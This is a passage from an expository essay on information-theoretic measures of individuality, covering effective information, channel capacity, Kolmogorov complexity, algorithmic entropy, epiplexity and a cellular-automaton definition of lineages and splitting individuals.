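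A researcher could also set the second coin uniformly, as Yang and colleagues do. I(S;S′) is then zero for every XOR machine, including one whose second coin always shows 0. A measure that ignores how the second coin actually behaves would mislead anyone who wanted to store a message in the first coin.

Or she could fix the environment in each of its states and see whether the result changes. Bourrat proposes something similar for evolutionary transitions, such as the change from single cells to multicellular organisms. On one account, outside conditions hold groups of cells together at first, and the transition is complete when the groups no longer need those conditions. Bourrat therefore requires that I(S′; do S) vary little when someone sets the environment to different states.

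The XOR machine passes this test because its first coin carries one bit of information whether the second is fixed at 0 or at 1. But I(S′; do S) is zero if someone tosses the second coin each minute. A system can therefore keep information in every constant environment and still lose it in one that varies.

### Uniform over which states?

Suppose a system has three states. State a leads to itself, and states b₁ and b₂ each lead to b₁ or b₂ with equal probability. If a researcher sets the three states with equal probability, a has probability 1/3 and the pair has 2/3, so EI is 0.918 bits. If she merges b₁ and b₂ into a single state b, the uniform distribution gives a and b probability 1/2 each, and EI rises to one bit, although only the list of states has changed. If she instead divides b into 99 states that all behave alike, EI falls to 0.08 bits.

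Dividing by the entropy of the settings, as Bourrat does when he compares systems of different sizes, doesn't help, because the three-state description then scores 0.58 and the two-state description scores 1.

This problem arises for the snail that stays active or withdrawn with probability 0.89 each hour. With these two states, EI is 0.5 bits. If a biologist instead divides activity into nine kinds, such as feeding and crawling, and the snail picks among them at random in every active hour, nine of the ten states are active. The uniform distribution then makes the snail active 90 per cent of the time, and EI is 0.20 bits.

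Hoel regards such increases as discoveries about causes. In one of his examples, a system has eight states. Seven of them lead with equal probability to any of the seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. He calculates an EI of 0.55 bits for the eight states and one bit after merging the seven into one. He calls this increase causal emergence, meaning that a coarser description can have more causal structure than the detailed one.

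Coarse-graining can't raise A*, but it can raise EI because merging states also changes the distribution over them. The eighth state has probability 1/8 in the detailed description and 1/2 in the coarse one. The extra information comes from setting that state four times as often, though the coarse description may well be more useful.

### Channel capacity

Shannon's channel capacity avoids the problem of listing states. It is the highest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can achieve:

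C = max I(S′; do S), over all distributions for S.

For states a, b₁ and b₂, capacity is one bit, and it stays the same however finely a researcher divides b, because the best distribution can always put half its weight on a. Both biologists get 0.5 bits for the snail. Hoel argues that the highest EI among a system's possible descriptions approaches its channel capacity as more descriptions become available.

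Capacity is the best candidate for a value that depends only on the mechanism, but it measures the most information a system could carry, which may be more than it does carry. For example, a leaky memory cell might keep a 0 forever but have a one-half chance each minute of turning a 1 into a 0. Its capacity over one minute is 0.32 bits, which is reached by storing a 1 40% of the time. If nobody writes to the cell, it soon reaches 0 and stays there, and its A* is then zero. Capacity is useful to an engineer who will write to the cell, but for an ant colony, the inputs that achieve capacity may be states that no colony ever enters.

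The environment also remains a problem. With the second coin's odds fixed, even odds for the first coin are already the best choice in the XOR machine, so the capacities are again 0, 0.531 and 1 bit. If the researcher may also choose the second coin's odds, she can get one bit from every XOR machine by making that coin always land on the same side. The capacity she can guarantee for all odds of the second coin is zero.

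### Objections to uniform interventions, and replies

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object that a uniform distribution is an artificial addition to the study of a natural system, and that its relevance to any actual system is an empirical question. They make the same point about capacity, since a sender may not use the inputs that achieve it.

They also show that maximizing EI can merge states with quite different effects. Setting the merged state has no definite effect unless we specify how often each original state occurs. A standard example is total cholesterol, which combines types that affect heart disease differently. The effect of raising the total depends on which type rises, and a uniform average assumes an equal mix.

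They also object that merging states and then looking two steps ahead can give a different result from looking two steps ahead and then merging, because uniform distributions usually don't stay uniform. If someone sets the leaky cell to 0 or 1 with even odds, a minute later it holds a 1 with probability only one quarter. Calculating EI for the next minute means resetting the cell to even odds, so the calculations for the two minutes don't describe one continuous history.

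Hoel anticipated the complaint that the experimenter imposes the distribution, and answered that the interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists. He is right about the conditional probabilities, which the engineer's experiment revealed, but the value in bits also depends on how she weights the interventions.

*Consilience in Causation* (2025), a later defence of causal emergence that Hoel co-wrote, accepts that every measure of causation it examines needs a distribution over interventions. It compares three, including the observed and uniform distributions. The observed distribution misses causes that never vary, such as those in a ring of copying cells that all hold the same value. The uniform distribution includes these but also gives weight to remote possibilities. In one example, a plant dies because someone's friend forgets to water it. The plant would also have lived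 if the Queen of England had watered it, so she appears to be as much a cause of its death as the friend. The problem is worse for organisms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of a snail's molecules is a living snail, so a biologist would learn very little about snails from a uniform distribution over them.

*Consilience in Causation* favors a local distribution, which gives equal weight to states that differ from the actual one in only a few places. It tests more than a dozen measures of causation on small simulated systems and finds cases of causal emergence with all three distributions. The exception is effective information with the observed distribution, which is ordinary mutual information and shows no emergence on average. These results are good evidence that causal emergence doesn't occur only with the uniform distribution. But they don't establish a single value for a system,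 and the paper leaves open how local the interventions should be.

The choice of distribution over interventions makes a large difference for systems with many parts. Suppose a memory has 100 binary cells that never change unless someone writes to them. If we set the memory to its actual state or a state that differs in one cell, with each of these 101 states equally likely, we get 6.7 bits of information. Allowing differences in up to two cells gives 12.3 bits, and allowing every possible state gives 100.

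## Can algorithmic information replace probabilities?

Every measure so far has needed a distribution, either over the states a system might have been in or over the settings an experimenter might choose. In 1965 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure of information that applies to one object by itself. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached similar ideas independently. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov's argument that probabilities suit "a stream of congratulatory telegrams", but that it isn't clear how to apply them to the information in a novel. An ant colony's history is more like the novel, because the colony has only one.

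### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. All programs run on the same universal computer, meaning one that can simulate any other. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another.

Compare three strings of a million bits each.

| String | Entropy per bit, from the frequency of ones | K(x) |
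|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | at most about 30 bits, plus a constant |
| First binary digits of π | about 1 | at most about 30 bits, plus a constant |
| Tosses of a fair coin | about 1 | about a million bits, almost certainly |

A program for the first string needs the number one million, which takes about 30 bits, and a fixed instruction to print that many zeros. The second needs the same number and a fixed routine for calculating π. These fixed parts account for the constants in the table. The third string comes from coin tosses, which almost always give a string with no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length have a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. The frequency of ones distinguishes the first string from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish π from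 the coin tosses.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. Algorithmic mutual information is the saving from describing two strings together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

up to a constant, where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Two copies of the same million coin tosses share about a million bits, while two separate series of tosses share almost none. The XOR machine has a counterpart here too. If s and e are separate series of a million tosses and s′ is their bit-by-bit XOR, then s and s′ share almost nothing, but they share about a million bits once e is given.

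Suppose a memory of a million bits keeps its contents from one minute to the next. The algorithmic mutual information between its present and next contents is the complexity of those contents. If they came from coin tosses, this is about a million bits, and it can be calculated without imagining other memories. But if the memory holds only zeros, or the digits of π, the value falls to a few dozen bits plus a constant. A memory that persists perfectly therefore scores low whenever its contents are simple, much as the frozen cell did when a researcher had only its own record.

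### The choice of computer

K depends on the computer, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this with programming languages. Someone can write a Java interpreter in LISP, so any Java program becomes a LISP program once the interpreter is attached. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the cost of the interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. That cost is the same for every x.

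The constant is negligible when the object is large enough. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, imagine two computers so different that each needs a 12-gibibyte interpreter to run the other's programs, far larger than any interpreter they know of. That length corresponds to an entropy of less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. Jaynes's example of a tiny entropy difference, one microcalorie at room temperature, is about 14,000 times larger.

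A year of hourly readings of whether a snail is "active" or "withdrawn" is a string of 8,760 bits. A two-kilobyte interpreter is about 16,000 bits long, so the invariance theorem allows the record's Kolmogorov complexity, K, to differ between two computers by more than the length of the record. For a single one-bit reading, K depends mostly on the choice of computer. The problem is worse for mutual information because it combines three complexities, each with its own constant, and the result may be much smaller than any of them.

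The theorem also does not guarantee that c is small. For any record x, we can build a computer that outputs x when its program is the single bit 1, and runs ordinary programs only when they are preceded by a 0. This computer is still universal, but it gives x a complexity of one bit and raises the complexity of other strings by at most one bit. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that a realistic computer has a small control head and no room to store arbitrary data in its design, and suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. That would rule out the computer built to favor x, but they leave the rigorous argument for later work.

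### How complexity is related to entropy

Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's agree on average. For a computable distribution P, meaning one whose probabilities some program can calculate, Grünwald and Vitányi give the relation

H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c,

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest programs form a code, and Shannon proved that no code of this kind can have an average length below the entropy. For the right-hand one, a program can first describe P and then use it to give each x a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so that likely strings get short descriptions.

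For the snail that stays as it is with probability 0.89, the entropy of a million hourly readings is about 500,000 bits. A short program can describe the snail's two transition probabilities, so the average complexity of such a record is also about 500,000 bits.

The term K(P) matters when P is complicated. Suppose P gives probability one to a single incompressible string of a million bits. P has zero entropy, but the string's complexity is about a million bits. This fits the formula because any program that calculates P contains the string. Shannon's measure assumes the distribution is known, while Kolmogorov's includes the bits needed to describe it. Similarly, a source that sends one of two novels has at most one bit of entropy, however long the novels are.

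Similarly, the average algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) lies between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P), up to a constant, where P is now the joint distribution. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) describes a construction in which the two kinds of information differ. In a version with coins, two laboratories receive identical sequences of 10,000 weighted coins. Half the coins land heads with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and their order has no short description. Each laboratory tosses every coin 20 times. For someone who knows the order, the two sets of results are independent, so their Shannon mutual information is zero. Yet their algorithmic mutual information is about 10,000 bits, because the order can be inferred from either set of results and used to compress the other.

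An observer who doesn't know the order, and regards every order as equally likely, also calculates about 10,000 bits of Shannon information between the two sets. In the dispute about what a single run contains, algorithmic information therefore agrees here with the ensemble analysis, not with the one that takes the hidden order as given. For one coin of unknown bias, two blocks of a million tosses share only about nine bits, and changing the programming language could easily change the algorithmic figure by more than that.

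### An entropy for one microstate

Physicists took up Kolmogorov's idea because Gibbs entropy belongs to a distribution, while a gas is in one microstate. Wojciech Zurek claimed in 1989 that algorithmic randomness measures the disorder of a definite state "without any recourse to probabilities", in an abstract that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces. His physical entropy has two parts. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) writes it as

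S_d = K(d) + H(P_d),

where d is the data an observer has about the microstate and P_d is the distribution over microstates that remain possible given d.

Suppose a box contains a million numbered molecules, each in the left or right half, and an observer reads the positions of some of them. The table omits constants.

| What the observer has read | K(d) | H(P_d) | Physical entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
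| Nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Half the molecules, in no simple arrangement | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All the molecules, in no simple arrangement | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| All the molecules, all on the left | about 30 | 0 | about 30 |

Shannon's term falls as the observer reads more, but the record in the observer's memory grows by the same amount. Reading the molecules lowers physical entropy only if the record can be compressed. This limit applies to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that seems to break the second law by sorting molecules. Information about a disordered gas gives the demon no net gain, because the disorder is now in its memory.

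Observers with different amounts of data therefore get nearly the same entropy for a disordered gas, although their Gibbs entropies differ. But Zurek's second term is Shannon's entropy, so an observer who has not read everything still needs a probability distribution. The first row of the table depends on giving every arrangement the same probability.

Peter Gács removed the observer's data from the formula. He divides the possible microstates into cells and gives a cell x the entropy

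S(x) = K(x) + log₂ V(x),

where V(x) is the cell's volume. He called the fine-grained version "algorithmic Boltzmann entropy", as he recalls in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, where he also relates it to Zurek's. If the cells are ordinary macrostates, the volume term dominates. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that a hundred macroscopic quantities, each to a dozen significant figures, take only a few thousand bits to write down, so S(x) is almost exactly Boltzmann's entropy. If the cells are tiny and equal in volume, the second term is constant and only complexity matters.

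For most states of the box, the size of the cells makes little difference to the entropy. With coarse cells, each containing all the arrangements with the same number of molecules on the left, an even split has an entropy of about a million bits, nearly all of it from the volume. With fine cells, each containing a single arrangement, a typical arrangement also has about a million bits, all of it from K. But if the molecules follow the binary digits of π, with 0 for left and 1 for right, the entropy is about 30 bits plus a constant with fine cells and about a million bits with coarse ones. Ebtekar and Hutter use fine cells for everything except reservoirs that mix quickly. They argue that the resulting entropy determines how much work one can extract from a particular state, while Gibbs entropy gives only the average over an ensemble. On this view, an engine that contained the right program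 could extract work from the box arranged by π.

Ebtekar and Hutter also derive a version of the second law. The probability that algorithmic entropy falls by more than d bits over a given interval is less than 2⁻ᵈ, apart from corrections for a constant and the length of the description of the dynamics. The derivation assumes that the cells form a Markov process, and they say it is still an open problem when real systems approximate one. Algorithmic entropy therefore doesn't need a probability distribution over states, but this second law still needs the probabilities in the dynamics.

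In practice, the distribution over states also tends to return. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference* (2015) notes that one can estimate K from Boltzmann entropy if the microstate is typical of its macrostate, and accordingly recommends relying on the conventional definitions. The assumption that a state is typical plays the same role as the earlier probability, and it would give the wrong value of K for the box arranged by π.

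### Explaining a single similarity

Janzing and Schölkopf use algorithmic information to reason about causes when there is only one example of each object. People already do this when they accuse a writer of plagiarism after comparing two texts. The principle is that if I(x:y) is well above zero, either one of x and y influenced the other or something else influenced both.

Two people might each write down 1,000 bits and produce the same string, beginning 110010010000111111, without having agreed on it beforehand. The string is the start of π in binary, so both could easily have thought of it independently. The length of a match is therefore poor evidence of a connection. The strength of the evidence depends on the complexity of the part that matches, which is small for π.

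Janzing and Schölkopf propose an algorithmic Markov condition for larger networks of objects. Under this condition, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the objects it doesn't affect provide no more information about it. They prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input that shares no information with the other inputs.

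Their comparison with statistics has the same structure as the puzzle of the frozen cell. Suppose two long, complex strings are identical. If each pair of matching bits is a separate draw from one joint distribution, a statistical test will show a dependence. If each whole string is a single draw, the data fit a distribution that gives both strings probability one. Under that distribution, the strings are independent and their mutual information is zero, so a statistician has nothing to explain. Under algorithmic information, the match needs an explanation in both cases, which seems right. This example is the strongest case for using K with single histories.

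Algorithmic information still leaves some choices to make. For actual strings of fixed length, Janzing and Schölkopf leave open how much shared information is enough to infer a connection, and compare this to the arbitrary cut-off in a statistical test. They also argue that causal claims are relative to background information. Even unrelated people have very similar genomes because they are human, so testing whether two people are relatives requires conditioning on what human genomes share. Two ant colonies likewise share information because both consist of ants. A biologist who wants to know whether one founded the other has to decide how much ant biology to treat as known, which is much like choosing a reference class.

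### Complexity as a prior

If we give each string x the weight 2^(−K(x)), the weights add up to no more than one, because no program is the beginning of another. They therefore behave like probabilities, although their total is less than one. Grünwald and Vitányi call this the universal distribution. By Shannon's formula, an outcome with probability 2^(−K(x)) carries K(x) bits of information, so K can be described as Shannon's measure under one particular prior. Ebtekar and Hutter observe that Gács's entropy has exactly the form of a standard probabilistic entropy with this prior.

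Choosing a computer is much like choosing a prior. A computer rigged to have a one-bit program for x is equivalent to a prior that gives x a probability of one half. Anyone who finds that prior unreasonable has the same reason to reject the computer.

It is an unusual prior, however. For every computable distribution P,

2^(−K(x)) ≥ 2^(−K(P)−c) P(x),

so it never falls below P by more than a fixed factor. A person who starts from it has ruled out no computable hypothesis, which was the condition that observers needed for their predictions to merge. Changing the computer also changes the weights by at most a fixed factor. By contrast, changing the reference distribution can move the A* of a million-bit memory anywhere between zero and a million bits. Replacing a choice with unlimited effects by one whose effects don't grow with the system is a real gain for large systems, but it doesn't help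 with the snail's two states.

Combining Kolmogorov complexity with interventions doesn't avoid probability distributions either. Doubrovinski (2026) proves in *Individuality from information and intervention* that the interventional conditions in an algorithmic definition of individuality match, up to constants, Shannon quantities for a uniformly distributed perturbation.

### Uncomputable quantities and practical compressors

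No program can calculate K(x) for every x. One can approach K(x) from above by taking a program known to output x, running all shorter programs in parallel, and noting which of them also output x. But some will still be running whenever the search stops, and there is no general way to tell whether any of them would eventually have output x.

Chaitin proved a related limit. Any formal system of mathematics has a number L such that no proof in the system can establish that a particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, say that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. We can therefore prove that a long record is simple by finding a short program that produces it, but we can't prove that it is highly complex. The confident entry for the coin tosses in the first table relied on knowing that a fair coin had produced them, which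 is a fact about probabilities. Upper limits on K don't limit mutual information either, because its formula subtracts one complexity from the sum of two others.

To get a number, researchers instead run a compression program and use the length of the compressed file as an estimate of K. Every compressor is based on assumptions about what form regularity takes. Lempel–Ziv compressors replace repeated segments with references to earlier occurrences. The binary digits of π behave like coin tosses in statistical tests, so at a typical point in the first million bits, the longest earlier match is only about 20 bits long. Specifying its location also takes about 20 bits, so the reference saves no space.

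A string can even be designed to defeat a particular compressor. The 1978 version of Lempel–Ziv cuts a string into phrases, each consisting of an earlier phrase plus one new bit, and stores the number of the earlier phrase along with the new bit. Write out all binary strings of length one, then of length two, and so on up to length 15:

0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001, …

The instruction "list all binary strings up to length 15 in order" produces 917,506 bits when the strings are written without commas. The compressor splits this sequence back into the 65,534 listed strings, because each one is new but its beginning is already on the compressor's list. Storing these phrases takes 1,048,543 bits if each phrase number uses only as many bits as it needs at that point, so the "compressed" file is 14 per cent longer than the original. Yet the instruction is a complete one-line description of the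 sequence.

Compressors can also miss shared information. Suppose a memory holds a million coin tosses and every bit flips each minute. The next contents follow from the present ones by a trivial rule, so the two strings share about a million bits. A Lempel–Ziv compressor searches the second string for segments of the first, finds only short chance matches, and gives an estimate of shared information near zero. A plug-in estimate based on pairs of bits detects the rule immediately. Janzing and Schölkopf explain that detecting a similarity involves searching through possible rules for deriving one object from the other. They present computable substitutes for K as the counterpart of the distributional assumptions that make statistical tests possible. If a compressor works well on a colony's record, that is evidence for the assumptions about the colony built into the compressor, and a researcher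 has to defend them as she would defend a mixing condition.

### Observers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov's definition puts no limit on how long the shortest program may run. Finzi and colleagues think this makes it unsuitable for real observers. Their main example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but haven't proved it. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million bits, the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and its complexity is at most slightly more. But the output looks like a million random bits to anyone who doesn't have the seed and can't try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

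Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only probability models that run within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average length of the data when P supplies the code. The second term, for the chosen program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. The length of the program is the "epiplexity", which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. They prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

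Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were estimated by training language models on elementary cellular automata. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, which means high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving as computing power increased, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are deterministic and equally short, so the differences come from what an observer with limited computing power can learn to predict.

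Epiplexity still depends on both probabilities and the observer. The E in its definition is an average over a random variable X, which requires a distribution, and the definition also includes the observer's time limit. The estimates also depend on the kind of neural network and how well the researchers tune it. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways, and the rougher method typically gives values several times higher than the stricter one, although the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

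A time limit can also make the information carried forward differ from the information carried backward. Shannon's mutual information is symmetric: the present state provides as much information about the next state as the next does about the present. A one-way permutation is a rule that gives every state a different successor and is easy to apply but hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such rules exist, predicting in the hard direction leaves more time-bounded entropy than predicting in the easy one, by a margin that grows faster than the logarithm of the state's length. They found a similar gap with eight steps of rule 30, which is believed to be hard to reverse. Their models predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as the Shannon entropy allows, but did persistently worse in the other direction.

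Suppose a system updates its state each minute using a one-way permutation. Over an ensemble with all states equally likely, A* has its maximum value because the permutation loses no information. An observer with limited computing power who sees the present state can compute the next one exactly, but one who sees only the next state can't reliably recover the present one. For such observers, a theory that defines individuals by the information they carry from past to future would have to specify whether an observer must be able to predict the future from the past or recover the past from the future.

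## How can individuality be defined for a single run?

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, so it might be possible to define an individual from a single history. Gregory Chaitin tried something close to this in the 1970s. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (1974), he recalls that John von Neumann designed a computer that could reproduce itself in an artificial universe but left the mathematics of evolution unsolved. Chaitin thought this mathematics would need exact definitions of "complexity" and "organism", and he defined complexity as the length of the shortest program.

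### Organization as shared information

For organisms, Chaitin (1979), in *Toward a Mathematical Definition of "Life"*, used the algorithmic mutual information among an object's parts. He could do so because Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, had defined program length in a way that obeys the same formal rules as entropy. The parts of an organism have a lot in common. An animal's cells, for example, carry nearly the same genes. Describing the parts together therefore takes fewer bits than describing each one separately, and the saving is

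K(x₁) + K(x₂) + … + K(xₙ) − K(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Chaitin also varied the maximum size of the parts, to see at which scales the saving appears.

Suppose we cut a picture of a million black or white cells into 1,000 parts of 1,000 cells each. If the cells came from coin tosses, the parts take about a million bits to describe, whether separately or together, so the saving is close to zero. This is an improvement on K alone, which gives random pictures the highest scores. But if the picture repeats one random part 1,000 times, like wallpaper with a complicated motif, the parts take about a million bits separately and only about 1,000 together, which is almost the highest possible saving.

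Collections of identical copies cause the same problem. The physicist Charles Bennett remarks that one bacterium seems much more complex than none, but only slightly less complex than a bottle full of its descendants. If a bottle holds 1,000 identical bacteria, describing them together instead of separately saves about 999 times the length of one bacterium's description. The bottle therefore scores as highly organized, although nobody would call it an organism. The measure also describes only a single moment, so it can't show whether anything persists.

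Chaitin's later work on life used probabilities again. *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) models organisms as randomly mutating programs and assigns a probability of 2⁻ⁿ to any mutation that an n-bit program can carry out.

### Scoring one actual pattern

Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani started from the problem that many candidates for individuality move, whereas A* follows a fixed set of variables. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, does not stay within any fixed set of cells for long. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani therefore represent an individual by a pattern, which specifies the states of particular cells at particular times. A separate criterion determines which patterns count as entities.

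One such criterion is complete local integration, which Biehl, Ikegami and Polani developed. To calculate it, one cuts a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₙ and takes

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) ].

For a given way of cutting a pattern into parts, the local integration is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The complete local integration is the lowest value over all ways of cutting the pattern, and the pattern is an entity if that value is positive. If a pattern consists of two independent halves, cutting between them gives zero, so it isn't an entity.

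The score describes one actual pattern, but calculating it requires the probabilities of that pattern and its parts. Suppose a memory cell never changes and holds a 1 now and a minute later. This pattern has only one possible cut. If p is the share of cells that hold a 1, the score is log₂(p/p²), or log₂(1/p).

| Share of cells that hold 1 | Score of this cell's pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
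| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 1 | 0 |

The cell and its history are the same in every row. Scoring a single pattern therefore does not solve the problem of the frozen cell, because the score is a comparison with other patterns that might have occurred.

Biehl and Polani's definition of action also refers to histories that didn't happen. An entity acts at a given moment if, in some other history with positive probability, a second entity occupies the same cells in identical surroundings and the two entities differ at the next step. The definition depends only on which histories have positive probability, not on how probable they are. If the actual history has probability one, there is no other history to compare it with, so no entity in it acts.

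### Lineages in a cellular automaton

In a November 2026 preprint, Doubrovinski tries to define individuals without any distribution over histories or environments. He uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same deterministic rule. A window is any finite set of cells at one time, and its content is the states of those cells.

Two windows at consecutive times form a step if every cell in the later one depends on some cell in the earlier one, and every cell in the earlier one influences some cell in the later one. The cost of the step is

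max{ K(new content | old content), K(old content | new content) },

where the programs also receive the rule and the two times. The cost is therefore high if much of the new content can't be computed from the old, or if much of the old content is lost. A chain of steps costs as much as its most expensive step, so a chain with a low cost can replace all of its content over time, provided that it replaces only a little at each step.

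The theory also requires a region to carry changes forward. To test whether a window transmits to a later one, we replace the earlier window's contents with each possible alternative, leave the rest of the grid unchanged and run the rule forward each time. A window of 4 by 4 two-state cells has 65,536 possible contents. A window transmits at level k if, for at least three quarters of its possible contents, someone who knows the rule and the surroundings can recover the replacement from the later window using at most k extra bits. A program of at most k bits must also locate the later window from the starting situation. Without this second condition, a researcher could assemble a "descendant" from individually chosen cells scattered across the grid.

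Two windows are separated at level k if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later window shares at most k bits with the replacement. With this threshold, a large window cannot both be separated from a later one and transmit to it. If both conditions held, each would fail for at most a quarter of the replacements. More than half of all replacements are nearly incompressible, so at least one of these would be recoverable from a later window that shares at most k bits with it. This is impossible once the earlier window holds more than about 2k bits.

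A lineage is a series of windows, one for each time, in which every step requires at most k bits and every window transmits to all the later ones. At a given time, two lineages belong to the same individual if they pass through the same window, or if one transmits to the other then or later, either directly or through other lineages. Individuals can therefore split and merge.

Doubrovinski illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one and later build a second ship from the old planks. Before the work starts, a change to the ship would affect both later ships. Once the planks have been replaced, a change to the stored planks would affect only the rebuilt ship, and a change to the hull would affect only the repaired one. On his account, one individual has become two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

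The definition also works for a memory that has held a million zeros for a year, which scores low on both A* and algorithmic mutual information. Unlike a faulty memory that resets every cell to 0, this memory is a lineage at a low k, because any other content would also have lasted. The definition formalizes the engineer's test of two memory cells.

### Telling exact copies apart

If two regions contain exact copies of the same object, a short program can compute each from the other, so we can't tell from their contents whether they are two individuals or parts of one. They are separate because a change to one copy need not affect the other.

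Doubrovinski compares two automata, each a row of cells with two bits per cell. Under the first rule, nothing ever changes. Under the second, the first bit of each cell stays in place and the second bit moves one cell to the right at every step. Both automata start with two copies of the same string in the first bits and 0 in all the second bits. Neither row ever changes from this start, so the two runs are identical. However, a change to the left-hand copy never reaches the right-hand copy under the first rule, while any change to the second bits eventually reaches it under the second. Any measure that uses only the run, whether based on entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, must therefore give both automata the same value despite this difference.

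One could object that the second bits are always 0, so nothing passes between the copies in the actual history, and the two automata differ only in what would have happened. Anyone who accepts the engineer's test as relevant to individuality has to accept this difference as relevant too, but then the actual run alone can't determine how many individuals there are.

A list of which changes affect which regions isn't enough either. Suppose each cell holds eight bits and a pattern ten cells long moves one cell to the right at each step. A second rule also moves the pattern, but replaces the eight bits of each cell with a single bit that records whether the number of 1s was odd. If the second rule leaves the original pattern unchanged, both runs are identical, and the same interventions make a difference in the same places. Yet a change to the pattern can carry 80 bits forward under the first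 rule and only ten under the second. The definition of transmission distinguishes the two rules because it measures how much information arrives.

### How the actual content matters

Transmission depends on what would happen to other contents, while the cost of a chain depends on the content actually present. This dependence on actual content is the part of the theory with no counterpart in Shannon's.

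If the starting object is simple, such as a square of 1s on an empty grid, a short program can compute the state of any region at any time. Chains anywhere on the grid then take few bits per step to describe, even chains of windows that drift through empty space, so only transmission can identify a lineage. A complicated object restricts where chains with such short descriptions can go. Suppose the object is a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with a random pattern, so it contains about a million bits. If each step of a chain takes at most 1,000 bits to describe, the chain can lose only about 1,000 bits per step, so it needs about 1,000 steps to get from the square to a simple window of empty cells. Averaging over all possible squares would hide this difference between simple and complicated objects, because nearly all squares are complicated.

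The proposition that states this limit needs a small change. It covers only windows outside the area that the object could have influenced, and by the definition of a step, no chain from the object can reach such a window. But the proof requires only that the window be empty, so it also works for empty windows inside the area.

### One square becomes four

The main theorem concerns the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a single 1, the four neighbouring cells are 1 after one step. After two steps, the only 1s are two cells away from the start in each of the four directions, because every other cell had an even number of neighbours that were 1. The same cancellation leaves four 1s at distance 4 after four steps, at distance 8 after eight steps, and so on for each power of two. Since the contributions of different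 cells add independently, the rule copies whole patterns in the same way. A square of side q therefore produces four exact copies of itself whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q.

Between these times, the four windows that travel outwards usually contain scrambled versions of the square, but each still determines the original exactly. Doubrovinski proves that each of these four fronts is a lineage, and that they are one individual at the start and four separate individuals from step q onwards. They stay separate because a change in one front spreads by at most one cell per step and the other fronts are moving away at the same speed, so the change can never reach them.

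The result holds for every threshold k from a constant c to q² minus another constant. For example, a square of side 100 has split into four by step 100 for thresholds from c to nearly 10,000 bits. Near q² the test becomes trivial, because k extra bits are enough to specify any replacement from scratch. Doubrovinski calls the range of thresholds over which a split holds its "persistence" and treats it as a graded measure of individuality. He doesn't calculate the constants, so the theorem applies only to squares that are large enough. A square of side 4 contains 16 bits, and its range is probably empty.

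This count covers the four fronts, which Doubrovinski chose. He also wants to find descendants with the theory without choosing them in advance, so he considers every connected window that carries the original square's changes and is close to the smallest possible size. The windows have to be connected because otherwise one could join the outer halves of the east and west fronts into a window that is the right size and determines the original square, but consists of parts of two individuals. He proves that, at large enough powers of two, every qualifying window overlaps exactly one front.

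It is only a conjecture that the lineages built from these windows also form four individuals at all times from q onwards. For a square of side 4, four windows of the same shape determined the original exactly at ten of the twelve times tested, but sixteen did at steps 12 and 20.

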